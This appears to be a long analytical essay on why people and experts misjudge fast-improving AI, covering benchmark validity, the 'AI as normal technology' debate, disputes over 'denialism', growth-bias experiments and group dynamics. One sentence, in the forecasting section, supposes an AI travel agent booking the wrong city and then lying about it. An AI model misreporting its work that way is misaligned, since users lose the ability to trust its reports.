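A benchmark has poor construct validity if a high score on it does not show that a model has the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of tests of whether AI can dangerously manipulate people. In some tests from one study, participants only said whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, being persuaded meant a small loss, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Neither kind shows whether AI could talk someone into seriously harming their own interests.

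Programming is the best real example of what happens when AI with high test scores is used for ordinary work. Narayanan, commenting on a chart of automation at Anthropic, recalls that many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their customers are better off.

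Even forecasters who expect very fast progress accept that AI can do well on benchmarks and still be unreliable at practical tasks. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also agreed that at the end of 2029 an AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably, because rare errors are hard to remove. These errors can be worse than those of a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not send a customer to London instead of Paris and then lie about it. They disagreed about how much high benchmark scores mean despite such errors.

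A gap between scores and usefulness may only delay AI's effects. Suppose that the time horizon on real work is k times shorter than on benchmarks, and that both double every d months. Real work then lags benchmarks by d × log₂(k) months. Naam estimated the gap at OpenAI to be a factor of 133, which is about seven doublings. The delay is about 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, and about four years if it doubles every seven months.

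This calculation assumes that the gap stays the same size. If AI improves more slowly at messy work than at tidy tests, the gap will keep growing and the sceptics will be right for much longer. Benchmarks can't show whether the gap is growing, but repeated trials of the same real work could, and Epoch AI's trials are a start.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to be just as transformative. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will slip out of human control. They offer their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about policy.

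They divide the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms decide to use the products and learn how. Organisations and laws then change to suit them. They argue that different things limit the speed of each stage, and that better AI directly speeds up only the early ones. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so governments and institutions have time to influence both.

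In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cite figures suggesting that people adopt AI slowly. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. These figures are old, and AI revenue has since grown much faster than forecasters expected, so they are weak evidence about the pace of adoption in late 2026.

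From this framework they derive several predictions:

- AI's transformative effects will take decades.
- A growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.
- Nor will it outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

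Their main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They want early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies, such as licences to build it or bans on releasing models openly. In their view these concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one model fails. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. (Military AI is outside their analysis.)

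So their view does not depend on AI being weak, and they accept that its capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. When the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 won them new readers, they replied that neither the launch nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to agree or disagree with them. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan says in the published text of *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 (Narayanan, 2026).

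Narayanan and Kapoor's view can look impossible to refute because it survives both good and bad news about AI. The joint statement partly answers this objection by providing a test. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. But they weaken the test by writing elsewhere that people might not recognise AGI even after someone had built it. The test also gives a result only late, once AI is already at work in the economy.

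An earlier sign would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and that no present estimate of AI's limits will apply to the resulting models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as the need to learn from real use. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

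Their tone on self-improvement has changed. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that people should take it seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart still stood at 0%. He predicts that even if AI did every task that people can clearly specify, people would still have essential work to do between those tasks. But he also thinks that a self-improvement loop with no people in it could end human control, and that governments should consider regulating it.

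### Which sceptical claims have held up

Results have overtaken some of the doubts that people expressed in 2025 and 2026.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI progress has hit a wall (various pundits, late 2025) | Wrong. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 40% to 94% in the following nine months |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 (joint statement, November 2025) | Wrong for mathematics within a year |
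| Rapid adoption has not happened in consequential work (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) | Out of date for programming |
| AI will not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) | Still true, but AI has drawn roughly level |
| Engineers will not become obsolete when AI writes nearly all code (Narayanan) | True so far |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 (joint statement) | Not yet due |

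Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen shared the sceptics' mistake about new science. They signed the same statement, though they noted that they only barely agreed with that part of it. Overall, doubts about what AI can do have held up less well than doubts about how much it would change its users' work.

### The dispute over "denialism"

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, argued in VentureBeat in late 2025 that the public was in "a collective state of AI denial". He wrote that people called AI output "slop" and the industry a bubble because they feared that humans would soon lose their intellectual supremacy. He compared this denial to the first stage of grief and warned that it would leave society less prepared.

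Rosenberg was right that AI was still improving quickly, but his evidence for his diagnosis of the critics is much weaker. He cites surveys in which 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI and 85% had increased their investment in AI, but investment would also rise in a bubble. He offers no evidence about why any particular critic holds their view.

In January 2026, the lawyer Richard Stevens replied to another version of Rosenberg's article in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters. Stevens objects that Rosenberg names no critic and answers no argument, and that calling people denialists turns readers against them before they have been heard. He also accuses Rosenberg of confusing denialism, the rejection of established facts, with denial, a common response to distress, though disagreement alone is evidence of neither.

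These objections are sound, but Stevens applies the term "denialism" only to extreme claims, such as that nobody uses language models or that AI systems never improve. Hardly anyone says either, so by his standard a person who insisted in December 2026 that AI can't write a working program wouldn't count as a denialist.

The political writer Yascha Mounk makes a more careful case in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, which Stevens was not replying to. Mounk argues against three kinds of denial, which hold that AI is incompetent, that it is a "stochastic parrot" merely repeating patterns in its training text, and that it will have little economic effect. He answers the second by saying that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world regardless of how it does the work.

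Only the first kind is a claim about capability. On the third, Mounk is closer to his opponents than he seems to notice. He attributes the lack of large productivity gains to regulation, professional interests and the slow reorganisation of firms, which is nearly Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. Unlike them, he thinks these barriers will soon give way. He also overstates his case when he writes that AI rivals "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields, since the models Epoch AI tested on office work a year or so later still fell short of an ordinary employee.

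Mounk names a critic, the writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" in The New Yorker and admitted never having used ChatGPT. But the complaints Mounk quotes are that AI hides bias, invents facts and makes heavy users lonelier. None of these is a claim that AI is incapable of a task. Refusing to try ChatGPT could be avoidance or a boycott.

It is easy to accuse anyone of wishful thinking. The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this too. An investor in AI companies wants the opposite to be true just as strongly. Some sceptics can also imagine rapid change. Naam doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, but he foresaw the steep fall in the cost of solar power, according to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

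### Making the charge testable

Testing whether a critic is in denial requires a statement by that critic that could be false, such as "No AI will be able to repair this kind of software fault by June." "AI is slop" doesn't qualify because it expresses a taste. The accuser then has to show that evidence against the statement was publicly available at the time, and that the critic had seen it or had refused to look.

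Even this would show only that the critic was wrong and stubborn. Denial also implies that the critic rejects the evidence because it is unwelcome. Such a critic can be expected to demand more proof of an alarming result than of an equally well-supported reassuring one. An accuser could check this by showing the critic two studies of the same quality, one in which AI succeeds at the critic's own job and one in which it fails, and asking how convincing each is. It would be some evidence of denial if the critic noticed a fault in the first study but missed the same fault in the second, instead of applying one standard to both. Rosenberg and Mounk report no test of this kind.

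### Criteria for reasonable doubt

Motives are hard to observe, so judging doubt by what the doubter does is more practical. The most useful habit is to state in advance what would change one's mind. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo did so in a November 2026 debate. According to the summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an explosion in AI capabilities will produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

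The answer to that one question will be only weak evidence about which of them is right. If we take Kokotajlo's probability as 50%, against Erdil's 20%, the event would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Predictions that can be checked sooner are more useful. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do neither by the end of that year, even Erdil's sceptical forecast will have been too optimistic.

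Reasonable doubters also test current systems. They use the strongest model they can get, try it on several tasks whose results they can judge, and repeat the test every few months. Daily use of AI is not always enough, since only a tiny share of ChatGPT users tried its thinking models. One person's experience also doesn't settle what AI can do in other kinds of work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack a basic ability to learn, which makes them less productive. The reader's experience is good evidence about that job, but weaker evidence about AI research, where more results are easy to check.

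Finally, people should revise their view when a prediction turns out wrong. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that three months of debates and new results moved his estimate to 2030 or sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view on a smaller point. They had attributed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but later wrote that they had been wrong, because new abilities now reach users instantly and people must keep deciding whether to adopt them.

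People should revise their views in proportion to the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor were right to wonder about people whose whole outlook changed because of one disappointing product. During 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI later by two to four years. In 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier as new results came in. People who follow the evidence normally revise in both directions. A forecaster whose estimates have been too low several times in a row, and who expects to have to raise the next one too, should raise it now.

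## Why do individuals misjudge fast-improving AI?

There are three common explanations for why people expect too little of AI. Some people project growth in a nearly straight line when it is exponential. Some judge AI by an old or free version, or by one memorable mistake. Others resist a conclusion because they would hate it to be true. Experiments support each explanation to some extent, but few of those experiments measured what people thought AI could do. Limited experience and wishful thinking can also make people expect too much of AI.

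### Straight lines and doublings

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. If it starts at κ and grows by a fraction ρ each period, its value after t periods is

f(t) = κ(1 + ρ)^t

A straight line through the first two values gives κ(1 + ρt) instead. Suppose that the time horizon of the best AI rises from one hour to two hours in four months. Counting in four-month periods, κ and ρ are both 1, and the two ways of extending the trend give these results:

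| Months from the start | Straight line | Continued doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 7 hours | 64 hours |

The straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year, which could be mistaken for an ordinary forecasting error, and by a factor of nine after two years.

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth exponential growth bias. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on it in 1975, using problems such as the growth of pollution. 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Hanjo Hamann, in *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022), criticises the experiment as flawed research that scientists kept citing, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. But other researchers have also found the bias using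 different designs.

Seeing more data points does not seem to improve people's forecasts of exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, suspected that people estimate a growth factor from the first few differences in a series. When the same curve has more points, those differences are smaller, so the forecasts come out lower. The 521 participants in a study by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, so people are not bad at extending trends in general.

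The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman showed in 2009 that the bias matters outside the laboratory. Households that underestimated compound growth more severely also borrowed more and saved less. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes their model of the bias. When a quantity starts at κ and grows at rate ρ for t periods, a person estimates its final value as κ(1 + ρ)^(βt). An accurate person has a β of 1, while someone with a β of 0.5 answers as if only half the time had passed.

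Schonger and Sele asked 227 Swiss students, none of them in science or mathematics, how many people would have a disease after 30 days if 974 had it now. The correct answer was about a million. Students who read that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.39. Students who read that cases were doubling every three days gave a median of 256,000, a β of about 0.80. The share who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%. Knowing about the bias was not much protection, since more than four-fifths of each group thought that most other participants had guessed too low. (People made the same error about real coronavirus cases, and *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports what happened when researchers corrected it.)

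AI researchers usually describe time horizons by their doubling time, so their readers see the more helpful description, but most of the public sees neither.

Expecting a steep curve to flatten is often sensible, because epidemics run out of people to infect and products run out of buyers. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and found that its steepest point had already passed. They meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast. Three months later, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled the longest 80% time horizon, so progress had not yet slowed.

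People who understand exponential growth can also forecast badly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time in the length of tasks AI can complete to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" by 2030. But an AI that can complete tasks that take a person 5,000 times as long is not obviously 5,000 times more capable, and the paper acknowledges that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

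### Meikle's tests of growth bias

Nathan Meikle, who teaches business at the University of Kansas, has tested most directly whether growth bias affects beliefs about AI. Meikle and Bonner, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, published two experiments with several hundred Americans in 2024. They concluded that people underestimate AI because of growth bias, and that people reject unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they have supplied the growth rate themselves. (Exponents are hard for everyone. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* values a penny doubled 64 times at "more than 184 billion dollars", which is too low by a factor of a million.)

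Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), develops the same two ideas in more detail and reports six online studies of Americans, all from before ChatGPT. In one, 455 people guessed how much a dollar in a bank would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10% interest, 61% guessed too low for year 20. At 50% interest, 98% did. The correct answer at 50% was about $3,325, and the median error was $3,285, so a typical guess was around $40. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 700% a year, which is faster than any rate Meikle tested.

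That study was about money. In another, in September 2017, 213 people estimated when computers or robots would be able to do various tasks, or had first done them. Meikle considered four of the tasks already done.

| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
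| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

These people clearly underestimated AI, but the study does not show why. Someone who had missed the news about poker would give the same answer without having extended any trend. Meikle's date for the cancer task is also debatable, because it seems to come from a television report in which IBM's Watson system matched doctors' choices of treatment, which is a different task. The participants' forecast for programming now looks too late, though. Their median date for AI writing programs comparable to human ones was 2030, and 15% said it would never happen.

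Meikle also expected the public to predict slower progress than experts had, but the public predicted faster progress. Among 388 laypeople, the median date for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 in an earlier survey of experts. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, the median was 2030 for laypeople and 2040 for experts. The comparison is loose because the expert surveys were several years older, so the laypeople had seen more progress. Still, people who can't work out compound interest evidently don't always expect AI to progress slowly. Many probably name a year that sounds plausible without thinking about growth rates.

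### Old models, free models and silly mistakes

People can also misjudge AI because they have seen little of it. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), Andrej Karpathy wrote that year that many people base their view of AI on one session with ChatGPT's free version. Axios distinguishes these doubters, who know AI mainly through glitchy chatbots and viral failures, from resisters, who understand AI but reject it. Of the two groups, only the doubters could be dismissing what AI can do.

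Experts disagree about how much free users miss. The television station KEYT reported that Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. James Landay of Stanford saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into the free versions. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quotes, notes that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects that OpenAI uses this phrase to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market. If someone can't think of anything to ask on an ordinary day, a better model may not improve their opinion much.

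AI's mistakes can mislead people even when they use a good model. AI often fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. If a person can't do simple sums, we reasonably infer that they can't do algebra, but the same inference can fail for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls the habit of judging AI this way "human projection" and tests for it with school mathematics problems. The version of ChatGPT used in the study got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. The 911 participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

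Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea on a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its failed answers, which other parents had judged equally useless but not equally reasonable. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to fit the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but only the second seems absurd. Of the parents who saw the more absurd failures, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable failures. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the absurd answers put people off a good product.

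The same habit can also produce overconfidence, because success on a hard problem raises expectations for everything else. In another of their experiments, participants chose between people and AI for each of two sets of problems, and people did better on one of them. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants chose AI for both sets when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

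A later experiment found less evidence that mistakes on easy tasks put people off using AI more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents with one error to 24 with three and 21 with five. But people who saw errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than people who saw errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

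The two results may be compatible. Before the bidding, Anthis and colleagues gave participants a summary of the tool's error rate, which ordinary users never get, and a person could draw even the "hard" diagrams fairly easily. Participants' general expectations of AI fell slightly further after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. Absurd failures therefore probably hurt AI's reputation, mainly among people who don't know how often it succeeds.

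### Whether a better model changes people's minds

If people misjudged AI only because they had used weak models, giving them a stronger one would correct their view. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 162 American participants. Each used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 or from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Beforehand, they read a page that described their model accurately, or as better or worse than it was. They then used the model to reproduce an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

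Participants did better work with stronger models, regardless of the page's claims. Changes in their opinion of the model were predicted by whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, but not by how well they did on the tasks. Before the tasks, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it.

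A sceptic who switches to a stronger model may therefore do better work and still underrate the model. But participants who expected a weak model did raise their ratings after using it, so experience had some effect. Tasks such as acronym jokes also gave a strong model little chance to show its ability, and no participant watched an agent finish a day's programming. Karpathy revised his opinion of coding agents within months once they worked on real code. This suggests that harder tasks would persuade people more, although he is not a typical user.

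Other recent studies mostly found that experience with AI lowers expectations of it. After working with AI, researchers in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) thought it was more useful than they had before, but that it saved less time and effort. Hacking contestants in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had expected AI to help them more than it did, and trusted it less afterwards. Some had used it badly, handing over too much of the work or asking repeatedly until they got an answer they liked. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' highest expectations fell slightly over three rounds of questions, though they still expected AI to matter a great deal.

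People who sign up for a study of AI tend to start with high hopes, so these results provide little evidence about how using AI would change the views of someone who thinks it is worthless. To find out, researchers would have to recruit doubters, give them a current agent and a task from their own field, and ask them before and after what they think AI can do.

### Conclusions people would rather avoid

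Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. People have a reason to hope that AI won't become very capable if their job, status or safety would suffer, and pressure from colleagues can add to that reason.

Meikle's study of 802 people comes closest to testing the claim about self-supplied growth rates. Participants chose from lists how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how much computers improved each year. The questionnaire then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years ahead. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

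On a seven-point scale, agreement with the implied result averaged 4.29 among participants who read about humans and 4.54 among those who read about chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. People were thus a little less willing to accept that computers would overtake humans than that they would overtake chimpanzees. But even the participants who read about humans averaged slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, leaning towards accepting the conclusion. The study therefore does not show that people generally refuse to believe what their own numbers imply.

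The chimpanzee comparison also has a weakness, because participants may have started by putting computers further ahead of chimpanzees, in which case the two groups were judging different numbers. Rejecting the result can also be logical, since an incredible conclusion is a good reason to reconsider the assumptions that led to it. Few people have a firm opinion about how many times more intelligent one thing is than another, and someone who picks 50% from a list may mean this year's rate, not the rate for the next half century.

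In another study, Meikle asked 639 people whether computers and robots would be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Agreement with statements like this averaged 4.16 when they appeared alone and 4.15 when they included a benefit, such as freedom for people to pursue their passions. It fell to 3.66 when they included a harm, such as mass unemployment. This effect is clearer, but participants were rating the whole sentence, so someone who expected AI to have the ability could still have given a lower rating because they doubted, as some economists do, that unemployment would follow.

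Meikle's last study, with 909 people, tested the two biases together. Participants were again less willing to accept a bad outcome than a good one (3.48 against 4.09), but faster growth did not significantly widen the gap. Growth bias and wishful thinking may each lower people's expectations without making the other worse, although Meikle acknowledges that an interaction might have appeared in a larger sample.

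People worry more about AI's effect on others than on themselves. The Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?* analysed a Pew survey in which nearly three in four workers were concerned for workers in general, but only one in three for themselves.

### Keeping humans special

A more personal threat is that AI may take away what people think makes humans unique. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing the news often seemed defensive and quickly turned to what AI couldn't yet do.

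Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes they thought humans shared with AI, including logic, language and memory, and ten they considered distinctively human, including humour, morality and love. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees. Merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

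But the researchers had also expected readers to play down the attributes that AI shares, and readers did not. They still considered logic just as essential to being human, even though machines could do it. This is almost the opposite of dismissing AI's capabilities, because the participants seem to have accepted that AI was advancing and responded by valuing other things more. Someone who says "AI can do the mathematics, but mathematics was never what made us human" has changed their values without misjudging the technology. The reaction would become dismissal only if it led people to deny what AI can do, which no experiment in this series tested.

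The experiments also took place just before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use AI routinely still feel threatened by its advances. People also don't always respond to human-like machines by distinguishing humans from them more sharply. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that AI with social and emotional skills can make people see other people as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the AI had abilities that humans lack.

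People may also mark down work because they think AI did it. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave participants two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI, and asked them to rate the logic of each. Around nine in ten correctly identified the AI text when asked. Among 49 people with no instruction in logic, the AI text scored 3.56 on average and the human text 4.20. Among 80 who had received some instruction, the scores were closer, at 3.46 and 3.78, mostly because this group rated the human text lower.

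When explaining their preference, participants tended to list only the strengths of the text they preferred, whether it was the human or the AI one. Those who thought AI reasoned poorly also tended to give the AI text a lower score. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinions of AI affect how they judge its logic.

Their experiment can't establish this, because everyone read the same two texts. The human text may simply have been better argued, and the AI text contained invented references. Participants may also have thought poorly of AI's logic because they had just read a bad example of it. A fairer test would use many texts and swap the labels, so that some people are told a given text is by a human and others that it is by an AI. Any difference between their ratings would then be due to the label.

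### Hope and money

The same motives can lead people to overrate AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces how industry leaders came to treat exponential progress almost as a law of nature. It quotes Sam Altman's 2021 claim that technological progress "follows an exponential curve" towards an unimaginably great future, and finds a similar certainty in Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Both men lead companies that need investors and customers to believe in rapid progress. The belief may still be true, and recent results support it better than the alternatives, but neither man is well placed to notice if progress slows.

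People with nothing to sell also misjudge AI. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, summarised in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), experienced programmers predicted that AI tools would make them 24% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. AI has become much better at programming since then, but the programmers were wrong about its effect on their own work, even just after finishing it.

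There are so many known biases that it is easy to find one to explain any opinion. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review a long list of them and note that several could lead people to either overrate or underrate the danger of AI. For example, someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate it, while someone who keeps seeing advertisements for safe products may underrate it. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test for such effects but report none of their own.

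### Which explanation fits the experts

AI experts follow new results closely, so experience with an outdated chatbot is unlikely to explain why their forecasts were too low. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation, since recent progress has surprised even Benjamin Todd and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who take both the power and the dangers of AI very seriously.

Growth bias is a better explanation, at least for measures that grow steadily. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to only 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, it had gained 0.75 hours in the previous four. Continuing to add 0.75 hours every four months would have brought it to about three hours by the end of the year, close to the median forecast.

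But the same forecast fits a horizon that doubles every seven months, a widely quoted figure that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* still used in February 2026. The experts may have understood exponential growth but applied an old rate, or they may have expected progress to slow.

Experts have also repeated the error after learning about it. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two benchmarks, and their predictions were too low. They were too low again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts' predictions were lower still, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The designers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, made progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, to surprise players. *Strategic Insights from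 Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the exaggerated pace proved more accurate than their real estimates.

Growth bias can't explain the sudden jumps, however. On François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, shortly before an OpenAI model scored 75.7%. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that score by extending the earlier ones. The experts who thought AI was decades away from solving famous mathematical problems had no trend to extend. They misjudged which problems would be hard for AI. Growth bias also doesn't explain why experts in the 2022 tournament expected far too much of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

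Of the three explanations, growth bias still fits the experts' errors best, but it probably reflects a habit of expecting trends to slow down rather than bad arithmetic. Forecasting surveys could distinguish the habit from the arithmetic by asking each expert for a doubling time as well as a forecast. An expert who predicts 3.4 hours has miscalculated if they gave a doubling time of four months, but has made a judgement about AI if they gave seven months.

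## Why does dismissal persist in groups after the evidence changes?

People decide how seriously to take a warning sign partly by watching one another, so a group can ignore a sign that most of its members would act on alone. Experiments on emergencies show this clearly. Fear of looking gullible, political loyalty and organisational habits could also keep people dismissing AI after the evidence has changed, but support for these explanations is mostly anecdotal. All of these influences could also sustain exaggerated beliefs.

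### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two other students, and some sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke.

| Company | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% of students |
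| Two other students | 3 of 8 groups |
| Two passive actors | 10% of students |

Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups reported it, although the smoke became thick enough to make people cough.

In an essay, Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, quotes the interviews that followed the experiment (Grace, 2021). Students who had stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others.

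The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person has private doubts, takes the others' calm as a sign that they have no doubts, and so stays calm too, which reassures everyone else. Using other people's reactions as evidence is reasonable in itself. Suppose a lone student would ignore real smoke 25% of the time, as in the experiment, and harmless vapour 90% of the time, a figure assumed here for illustration. If two companions each judged independently and stayed calm, their calm would favour the harmless explanation by (0.9 ÷ 0.25)², or about 13 to 1. But if they are calm only because they are watching you, their calm is almost no evidence either way.

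Embarrassment may also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. They were slower to help when they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted.

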